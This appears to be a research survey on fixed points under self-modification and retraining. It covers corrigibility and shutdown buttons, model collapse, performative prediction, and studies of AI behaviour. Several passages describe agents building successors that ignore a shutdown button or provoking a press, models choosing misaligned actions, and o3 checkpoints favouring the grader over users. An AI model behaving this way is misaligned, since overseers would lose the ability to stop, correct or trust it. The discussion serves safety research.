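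Causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, reply that such problems reward irrationality. On this view, the causal agent is right to rewrite itself early, because that causes a large gain, and right to take both boxes later, because that causes a small one. An agent can gain by becoming irrational, but its later choice is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how it reasons, so any agent can win the million by predictably taking one box. The two sides disagree about whether rationality applies to single acts or to the rule that produces them, and reflective consistency counts in favour of a rule only if rules are what should be judged.

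Self-consistent beliefs can also be disastrous. In another example, Death has perfectly predicted whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting there. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. A causal agent that expects to stay would rather flee, and one that expects to flee would rather stay. Its beliefs are consistent only if it thinks it has a 50.05% chance of staying, which makes the two options equally attractive. It then values each at $499,500, as if it had about an even chance of survival, although it knows that Death will find it either way. It would therefore refuse to pay $1 for a random coin that Death can't predict, which would give it a 50% chance of survival.

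### Shutdown behaviour that successors lose

Goal preservation is a problem for designers who may have chosen the wrong goal. They need a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction, but a correction usually makes things worse by the standards of the agent's current goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the simplest case, a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

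A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work, because the agent will resist a press if the reward is too low and seek one if it is too high. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a method based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. The agent has a normal utility function, N, and a shutdown utility function, S, which applies after a press. The method adds a compensation f to S that depends on the agent's earlier action a:

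f(a) = expected N without a press − expected S with a press

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't sacrifice any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

However, the compensation also removes any reason to build obedient successors. In one of their examples, the agent writes software for the machinery on a building site. Suppose that including a stop function slightly slows the work:

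| Software | N without a press | S with a press | Compensation | Total with a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button, no matter how likely a press is or how much damage the machines would do. If the agent lost nothing by keeping the stop function, it would be indifferent and would keep it only by chance. Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of the requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a normal maximizer until someone presses the button won't give up anything to keep the button working.

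Another flaw is that the method can reward the agent for causing the button to be pressed. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, its expected utility rises from 5 to 10. This happens because the compensation for a press equals the average utility in cases without a press, and those are now all heads.

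Penalizing the agent for creating disobedient successors would give it a reason to look for loopholes in the penalty. Requiring it to preserve shutdown behaviour above all else could make it use its resources on endless checks that the behaviour is preserved.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a goal as recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives an agent reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. This definition refers to itself, but it can be made precise with Tarski's fixed-point theorem. Given any set of goals, one can keep the corrigible ones that lead only to successors with goals in the set. This operation is monotone, so there is a largest set that it leaves unchanged. That set contains the goals whose successors stay corrigible in every generation. To use the definition, an agent or its designers must still work out which actions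 would create agents with goals outside the set, and the paper initially assumes they know this.

### Is corrigibility a basin of attraction?

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano suggests that successors might become more corrigible. Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences, including any mistakes in them. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want a better approximation. If each generation halved the error, an initial error of 8 would become 4, then 2, then 1, whereas a goal-preserving agent would pass on the full 8. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so designers only have to get close enough.

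One objection to corrigibility is that it conflicts with goal-directedness. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains that researchers considered corrigibility unnatural because rational agents should want to keep their current preferences. Christiano replies that an agent that follows its overseer's short-term preferences turns off because the overseer prefers it to. Omohundro treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as odd exceptions, but Christiano expects powerful AI systems to have such preferences because their overseers will care what goals they have.

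Both arguments can be right about different agents. If an agent wants to cure a disease and accepts correction only as an added rule, the rule may hinder the cure, so the agent has a reason to weaken the rule. Christiano also warns that an agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values may become an adversary if their values diverge even slightly. If accepting correction is the agent's only goal, goal preservation favours corrigibility. Max Harms has proposed designing agents this way, but said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work has tested the idea.

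An agent might also lose its corrigibility while trying to keep it. One critic of the basin argument imagined an AI that adopts its supervisor's attitudes. It learns how much the supervisor loves a friend and comes to care about the friend too. It then decides to obey the supervisor unless the supervisor tries to hurt the friend, so it is no longer fully corrigible. A defender replied that this kind of drift threatens every goal. The critic agreed, but thought the basin was supposed to solve this problem.

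### Evidence for a point and for a basin

Showing that a corrigible agent is a fixed point means showing that this particular agent would keep its disposition to accept correction, whatever changes were available to it. A proof about an idealized agent could show this but would leave open what happens to a slightly different agent. Similarly, a bank-run forecast of 60% is self-consistent, but a forecast of 61% moves further from 60%.

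A basin claim covers all the agents within some distance. Testing it would require giving agents many different defects and following their successors for several generations to see whether the defects shrink. Researchers would also need a measure of corrigibility that reflects an agent's motives as well as its behaviour. They would then have to compare the largest defect from which agents recover with the errors that ordinary development introduces.

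The more independent ways an agent could drift, the less likely it is to recover from all of them. With 1,000 ways to drift and a 99.9% chance of recovering from each, it would have only a 37% chance of recovering from them all. Defenders of the basin argument reply that the chances aren't independent, because the same wish to find and fix mistakes would correct every kind of drift. This reply is weakest for defects that damage that wish or the agent's ability to notice mistakes. Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes would take an agent out of the basin.

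Evidence from a few generations may not extend to later ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that when a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, developers have to recheck any guarantee they established for the old one. The review calls it an open question whether goals and safeguards persist over long sequences of updates.

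### Goertzel's metagoals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, tries to design stability into the system with a metagoal, which is a goal about how the system's other goals may change. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal directs the system to modify itself so that

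d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

for some c below 1. Each change must therefore be smaller than the last by at least a constant factor.

Goertzel's space consists of probability distributions over the system's possible states, which include its memory and goals. A map F takes each period's distribution to the next period's. Goertzel argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average, so the system should converge to a unique fixed distribution, as in Banach's theorem.

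This doesn't follow, because the metagoal compares successive changes in one system, while a contraction brings different systems closer together. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe a system's goals, and each update halves y and leaves x alone. Each change is half as large as the one before, so the metagoal is satisfied for c = 0.6. But two systems that start with x = 0 and x = 10 will always be at least 10 apart, and every point with y = 0 is fixed. The metagoal still makes the goals settle somewhere, but the total change can approach 1/(1 − c) times the first change.

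Even if F were a contraction, the goals might not be stable, because the fixed point is a distribution. Consider a system that has one of two goals and switches between them with 40% probability each period. F then reduces the distance between any two distributions to a fifth, and the only fixed distribution gives each goal a probability of 50%. Once the system reaches this distribution, the probabilities stay the same, but the system still switches goals every 2.5 periods on average. Goertzel expects the metagoal to keep such fluctuations small, which is a separate claim from the existence of a fixed distribution.

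For systems with abundant computing power, Goertzel proposes a looser metagoal based on Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. Under this metagoal, no single change in the system's goals may exceed a limit k. The system should also keep its future distributions within a compact convex set, make them depend continuously on earlier ones, and search for modifications that meet these conditions, for example by simulating variants of itself.

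A program running on a computer with finite memory has a fixed distribution whatever its goals, even without a metagoal, if the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. The possible distributions then form a simplex and F is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem applies. Small changes can also build up to large ones under the limit k, since 1,000 changes of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 10.

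Nobody can check Goertzel's conditions yet because he doesn't specify the distance d. If researchers chose d, they could start copies of a small system with different goals and measure whether the copies converge. But a poor choice of d could hide a dangerous change, which is one of seven ways Goertzel says the argument could fail. Others include random disturbances that overwhelm the metagoal, rare extreme events, and modifications that gradually weaken the metagoal's influence. In some versions, the system can also change the metagoal and d. Goertzel then analyses the system with a second, permanent distance, which he also leaves unspecified. He describes his proofs as rough sketches and aims to influence how systems develop without guaranteeing the result.

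### Many possible results of reflection

Designers who don't know which goal to give an AI might hope to find it through reflection on human values. John Rawls described a reflective equilibrium, in which a person has revised general principles and particular judgments until they support each other. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity, and consists of the values people would converge on if they were better informed and more rational and had discussed their values at length. In both cases, reflection is treated as a map from values to revised values, and the aim is to find a fixed point.

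Self-modification may have many fixed points. Someone who values both honesty and kindness might resolve conflicts between them by favouring whichever currently seems more important. Depending on the starting point, this person could end up believing in complete frankness or in white lies, and would approve of the result either way. Preferences about which preferences to have don't necessarily determine which result is better, since they can conflict too.

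Some alignment researchers see no problem with having many possible fixed points. They argue that many of them are good, and that any procedure with only one possible result must favour that result somewhere in its design. On this view, people need a way of reflecting that they trust. Others worry that designers who don't understand the process they have started will get a bad result. One of them would expect reasonable results from people who deliberated for thousands of years, but wouldn't trust a series of language models that did the same and then decided how to train their successors.

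## What trained networks do before any fixed point is reached

The retraining theorems assume that a developer finds the best model for each dataset, has unlimited data, and repeats the process until the model stops changing. Training a neural network differs from this in five ways:

- The loss isn't convex in the parameters. A dataset may have many best fits, and training may stop at a model that isn't one of them.
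- Updates are partial. Training takes many small gradient steps, and a developer can deploy the model after any of them.
- The data are a finite sample, so the model also fits accidents of that sample.
- The environment changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.
- Developers stop when the budget runs out or the results are good enough, whether or not the model has settled.

A network trained this way may be close to an attracting fixed point, in a cycle, or drifting slowly. To help tell these cases apart, researchers can measure the residual, compare runs from different starting points, and disturb a run to see whether it returns.

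| Behaviour | Residual | Runs from different starts | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracting fixed point | Falls to the level of chance variation | Meet, if they start in the same basin | Returns |
| Attracting cycle | Stays above zero and repeats | Join the same cycle | Returns to the cycle |
| Drift with nothing to correct it | Often small, but doesn't shrink | Stay apart | Stays displaced |

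An experiment that covers only one update can show at most a tendency, meaning the direction in which that update moves the model.

### Contraction in predictions instead of parameters

A network's loss is usually convex in its predictions, even though it isn't convex in its parameters. Squared error, for example, is a parabola in the prediction. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, use this fact to prove a contraction theorem. They assume that people react to a model's predictions, and they measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. Each round of retraining then multiplies this distance by at most

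√(Cε) × M/γ

Here γ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction, M is the loss's steepest slope, and ε is the sensitivity of the data to the predictions. C is, roughly, a limit on how much rarer any kind of case can become because of deployment. If the product is below 1, retraining converges to a single set of predictions, though many parameter settings may produce them.

The theorem measures sensitivity with the χ² divergence, which is infinite if one model produces cases that never occur under the other. An example from Mofakhami and colleagues shows why they need such a strict measure. In a simplified version, a model predicts a·x, where a is a number between 1 and 3. Deploying the model moves every case to x = a, and the best prediction is always 3.75, so retraining replaces a with 3.75/a. The model with a ≈ 1.94 is stable, but a run that starts at 1.5 alternates between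 1.5 and 2.5 forever. A run that starts at 1.6 alternates between 1.6 and 2.34, so runs that start near the first cycle don't converge to it either. Rescaling x can make the cases move arbitrarily little, but the cycles remain.

The theorem also requires that averaging the predictions of two permitted models gives another permitted model. Networks of a fixed size generally don't have this property, so Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for them, using squared loss. The limit on the factor doubles, and retraining reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. The neighbourhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the best prediction for each dataset. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the first result by measuring sensitivity differently, and proved that the new rate is the best possible under their assumptions.

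Mofakhami and colleagues tested the theory on credit records, using a network with six hidden units. In their simulation, the bank rejects an applicant with a probability equal to the network's prediction plus a constant δ. Rejected applicants then change the features they can manipulate to values drawn at random from other applicants. For networks, the factor in the theorem is 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.22 at δ = 0.9 and 0.86 at δ = 0.7. Retraining converged at both values of δ, and also with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units.

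At δ = 0.9, however, the bank rejects at least 90% of applicants whatever the network predicts, so the network has little influence on the data. The guarantee requires δ above 2/3, so it covers only settings where most applicants would change their features anyway. The researchers also tracked the network's loss before and after each shift in the data. A loss that stops changing suggests a fixed point, but the network could still be switching between different predictions with the same loss. Comparing successive sets of predictions would measure the residual directly.

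### Deploying after every gradient step

These theorems still require the developer to find the best network in each round. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, instead analyse a developer who takes one gradient step on a new case, deploys the result, and repeats. They look for stationary models, for which the average gradient of the loss on the model's own data is zero. A stationary model is a fixed point of the average gradient step, but full retraining might replace it with a better model elsewhere in parameter space.

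Let b be the most that the shift in the data can change a model's average loss, per unit of change in the deployed parameters. If the noise in the gradient has a constant size σ, then after T steps of size 1/√T the average squared gradient is at most

constant/√T + 4b(σ + b)

The first term vanishes with longer training, but the second remains. With b = 0.01 and σ = 1, the second term is about 0.04, which allows a gradient of about 0.2. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one sets no upper limit on the strength of the feedback, but its guarantee weakens as the feedback gets stronger. It also requires a loss that is bounded or changes at a limited rate as the data move.

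The bound applies to the average size of the gradients over all the steps, so it doesn't show that the parameters converge. They could keep circling, as the players' strategies do in matching pennies, as long as that average is small enough.

Deploying less often helps. If the developer takes K gradient steps between deployments, and the gradients themselves are bounded, the part that doesn't vanish becomes

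(8b/K) × (σ√(2K) + 2Kb)

For the same b and σ, this is about 0.013 at K = 100 and approaches 0.0016 as K grows. Xie, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *SPRINT-SVRG*, instead reduce gradient noise. Their method converges faster, and its remaining error no longer depends on the noise but still depends on how sensitive the data are to the model.

Li and Wai's experiments are consistent with this. On 800 artificial cases, the squared gradient fell quickly and then levelled off during a million steps, at a higher value when the data reacted more strongly. They also trained a spam filter with 3,421 parameters on 4,601 emails, while simulated spammers altered their messages to get past it. The filter came close to a stationary model within 100,000 steps. The strength of the spammers' reaction made little difference, which Li and Wai suspect is due to how they simulated the spammers. The squared gradient is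 a residual, so a low value shows that training has nearly come to rest. Only runs from different starting points could show whether it always comes to rest at the same point.

### Finite samples and a changing environment

Finite data add an error to each update, and feedback carries that error into later updates. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, separate a retrained model's error into two parts. One comes from chance variation in the latest sample, and the other comes from the errors of an earlier model that influenced the data in that sample.

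Suppose each round removes a tenth of the inherited error and adds an independent new one. The total then levels off at about 2.3 times the new error, as in the earlier example of agents that partly correct their goals. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for error from the latest sample, would contain the stable model about 61% of the time. Gao and colleagues found such overconfidence in three kinds of experiment, including one with a router that assigns questions to language models and learns from the responses it has chosen to collect. Because of these errors, a retrained model keeps moving even when the exact map has an attracting fixed point. A developer therefore has to compare the measured residual with the amount expected from chance alone.

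The people sampled may also react to a model's predictions differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose developer sees data only from existing users. In the worst case, existing users make the app's predictions come true while potential users do the opposite. The model then appears stable on the developer's data but would fail on the wider population. Rodemann and colleagues prove bounds on this error and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

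*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives population ageing as an example of an outside change, because it alters a hospital's data regardless of what its software predicts.

Hardt proves that the effect of the starting point can disappear under retraining even if the environment never settles. Suppose a video platform retrains a model every six months to predict average watch time, which is 1 plus half the prediction in summer and 3 plus half the prediction in winter. From any starting point, the predictions approach a cycle that alternates between 3.33 and 4.67. Two runs therefore converge to each other without reaching a fixed point, and the residual, the gap between successive predictions, approaches 1.33. Each model is trained on one season and used in the next, so its prediction error also approaches 1.33.

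If the constant part of watch time rises steadily by 0.1 every round, the predictions eventually trail the current fixed point by 0.4, and the residual stays at 0.2. Two runs will again meet, but their predictions will keep changing as the fixed point moves.

### Why models trained on generated text can collapse

Many experiments have trained several generations of models, each on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) drew wide attention to the danger. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) summarizes the finding as a feedback loop in which errors compound and performance declines.

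For example, suppose a model learns the frequencies of words perfectly from a text of 10,000 words, then writes the 10,000 words that train its successor. A word that appeared once in the original text has a 37% chance of not appearing in the new one. If it doesn't appear, no later model can produce it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly attributes collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data.

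Hardt points out that a model trained on unlimited text from the one before would reproduce that model exactly. Every set of word frequencies would then be a fixed point, so when the text is limited, nothing corrects the sampling errors. They build up, like errors in a goal that each agent copies to its successor. This drift can end only when a single word is left.

The way a model generates text can speed up this drift. Developers often lower a setting called the temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. At a temperature of 0.3, a model raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two words start at 60% and 40%, the first rises to 79% in the next generation and 99% in the one after. An even split is now a repelling fixed point, and using only one of the words is an attracting fixed point, so the model would collapse even with unlimited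 data.

### Replacing data and keeping it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether collapse depends on discarding old data. The researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round, the latest model generated a dataset as large as the original. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch, either on the newly generated stories alone or on those stories plus all the data from earlier rounds, including the original dataset.

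When newly generated text replaced the old data, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round for every model size, and it rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the data accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger size of the accumulated datasets explains only part of this difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of only generated text still got worse, though more slowly.

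Other kinds of model gave less uniform results. A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules got much worse in its first round on generated data, then changed little over the rest of the eight rounds. One would expect this levelling off near a worse fixed point, though eight rounds are too few to rule out a slow drift. When new data replaced the old in each round, models that generate pictures of faces collapsed until nearly every picture showed the same face. When the data accumulated instead, their error still rose, but much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a different model, with much less data, deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated.

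They explain the main result with a sequence of linear models, each fitted to data from the previous one. With replacement, every round adds the same squared error c, so the total after n rounds is cn. With accumulation, round i contributes only a share 1/i of the data, so its noise adds about c/i². The sum

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

never exceeds about 1.64c. If the developer instead generates i fresh datasets in round i and discards the old ones, the round adds c/i, and the total grows slowly without limit. After 100 rounds, the three totals are 100c for replacement, 1.63c for accumulation and 5.2c for the growing dataset.

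Models can have bounded error without being attracted to the real data. Suppose a developer has collected nine datasets and an accident distorts the model that generates the tenth. In Hardt's idealized setting, where every model matches its data exactly, the next model keeps a tenth of the distortion, and every later model reproduces that tenth. Accumulation makes the drift much slower, but without new real data nothing reverses it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating so much generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

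### How fresh real data restores a fixed point

New real data supply the missing correction. Let P* be the real distribution of text and Pₜ the model's distribution in round t. If the next training set consists of a fraction λ of text from the model and 1 − λ of new real text, Hardt's analysis gives

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*)

P* is now an attracting fixed point for any λ below 1. With 10% real text, the error halves in about seven rounds. The error still goes to zero if the share of real text shrinks slowly enough. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of its initial size. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size.

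Keeping all the old data slows this correction. If each round adds 10% real and 90% generated text to a growing collection, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Accumulation limits the damage from sampling noise, which Hardt's calculation leaves out, but it also preserves the first model's mistakes.

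*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves a related result for models that can't match their data exactly. Here λ is the amount of generated data relative to real data, so it can exceed 1. Retraining is locally stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1

where ε measures how far the first model is from the real data, and L and α describe the smoothness and curvature of the training objective. If Lε/α is 0.25, the developer can use up to four generated images for every five real ones. Experiments with three kinds of image generator on two standard collections of pictures supported the theory. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and in Hardt's idealized setting any finite λ is enough.

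When the training mixture includes fresh real data, the theory predicts that models return to a fixed point after being disturbed. The most direct test would be to distort one generation and measure how much of the distortion remains several generations later. A stable error score is weaker evidence, because when each generation's data is added to the earlier data, the score can stay almost constant while an old mistake persists.

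### Text about how AI systems behave

Training text also includes descriptions of AI systems, and these may influence how a model behaves. If people then write about that behaviour, what they write becomes training text for the next model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the first half of this loop. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of these choices from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models useful assistants weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

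The experiment shows only a tendency, because it traces a single step, from text to behaviour. A fixed point would also depend on how behaviour changes what people write. Suppose each extra percentage point of negative text raises misbehaviour by half a point, and each extra point of misbehaviour adds half a point of negative text. A disturbance would then shrink to a quarter of its size with each generation of models. If both effects were 1.5 points instead, it would more than double. The effect of misbehaviour on text could be weak or even negative, for example if reports of misbehaviour led developers to remove negative text from their data.

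Researchers could look for a fixed point by training several generations of networks, with each generation's behaviour determining the training documents for the next. They could start one series with mostly favourable text and another with mostly unfavourable text. If the two series kept behaving differently, the loop would have more than one fixed point or would correct its errors very slowly.

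### Long conversations between copies of a model

When two copies of a language model talk to each other, each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Anthropic described a recurring end state of such conversations in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When the copies had no particular task, 90% to 100% of their conversations soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in emojis or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and had also seen it in other Claude models.

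The map here adds a message to the transcript, so the transcript always grows and the map has no fixed point. Only a summary of the conversation, such as its topic or tone, could stop changing. That summary might not determine what comes next, because the model also reads all the earlier messages.

Anthropic's evidence covers different starting points. When a model was given a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of test conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. This suggests that the state attracts conversations from outside its usual starting points, but most conversations with a task either lie outside its basin or approach it slowly. Longer conversations could distinguish these explanations. To test for a return after a disturbance, researchers could insert a practical question once the copies had reached the end state, and compare these conversations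 with undisturbed ones. If the messages are nearly empty, a low residual may mean only that neither copy has anything to respond to.

### Behaviour that depends on when training stops

A model's behaviour can also change during a single training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often.

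Stopping this run early would therefore have produced a model with a different tendency. The researchers examined only part of training, so the drift could later level off at a fixed point, continue or reverse. Researchers could test more checkpoints to see whether the changes were shrinking, and train from different initial models to see whether the runs led to the same behaviour. They could also train a late version to favour its users, resume the original training, and see whether the preference for the grader returned.

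Safety arguments that describe only the end of training do not cover what a network does before then. The Scientist AI design, which separates a predictor from the software that selects its forecasts, has an ideal endpoint at which the predictor's probabilities follow exactly from its prior assumptions and data. Bengio and colleagues argue that this endpoint is safe if their guardrail works well enough when it uses those ideal probabilities. They then ask whether training could produce dangerous predictors before reaching it. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the probability of a specified harm above a set limit, even with the guardrail in place.

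Their answer divides predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when a network's parameters are random, as they are before training. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every training step,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The probability within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too, which proves the bound. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out.

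The argument therefore depends on the reasons for expecting R and C to be small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The predictor would have to underestimate the danger of one answer after another, while staying accurate enough elsewhere to keep its loss low. If a harmful plan needed 30 such errors and each had an independent 50% chance of occurring, only about one predictor in a billion would make them all. They argue that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so does not directly favour the dangerous ones.

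Both arguments are weaker if the errors share a cause. A network that has learned one mistaken idea about what counts as harm could make all 30 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues allow for this possibility, since C includes any accidental connection between dangerous errors and the features that training favours. But they assume C is small enough and don't measure it. R is also hard to estimate. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so researchers can't generate many low-loss networks at random and count the dangerous ones.

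Unlike a claim about the endpoint, the bound doesn't require training to converge, but it applies to each step separately. If a developer deploys 1,000 checkpoints, each with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, they can guarantee only that the chance of deploying a dangerous one is at most one in a thousand. Choosing a checkpoint by how well its deployment turned out would also break the rule that consequences must not influence training, so Bengio and colleagues require developers to choose between checkpoints using only measurements on the fixed dataset.
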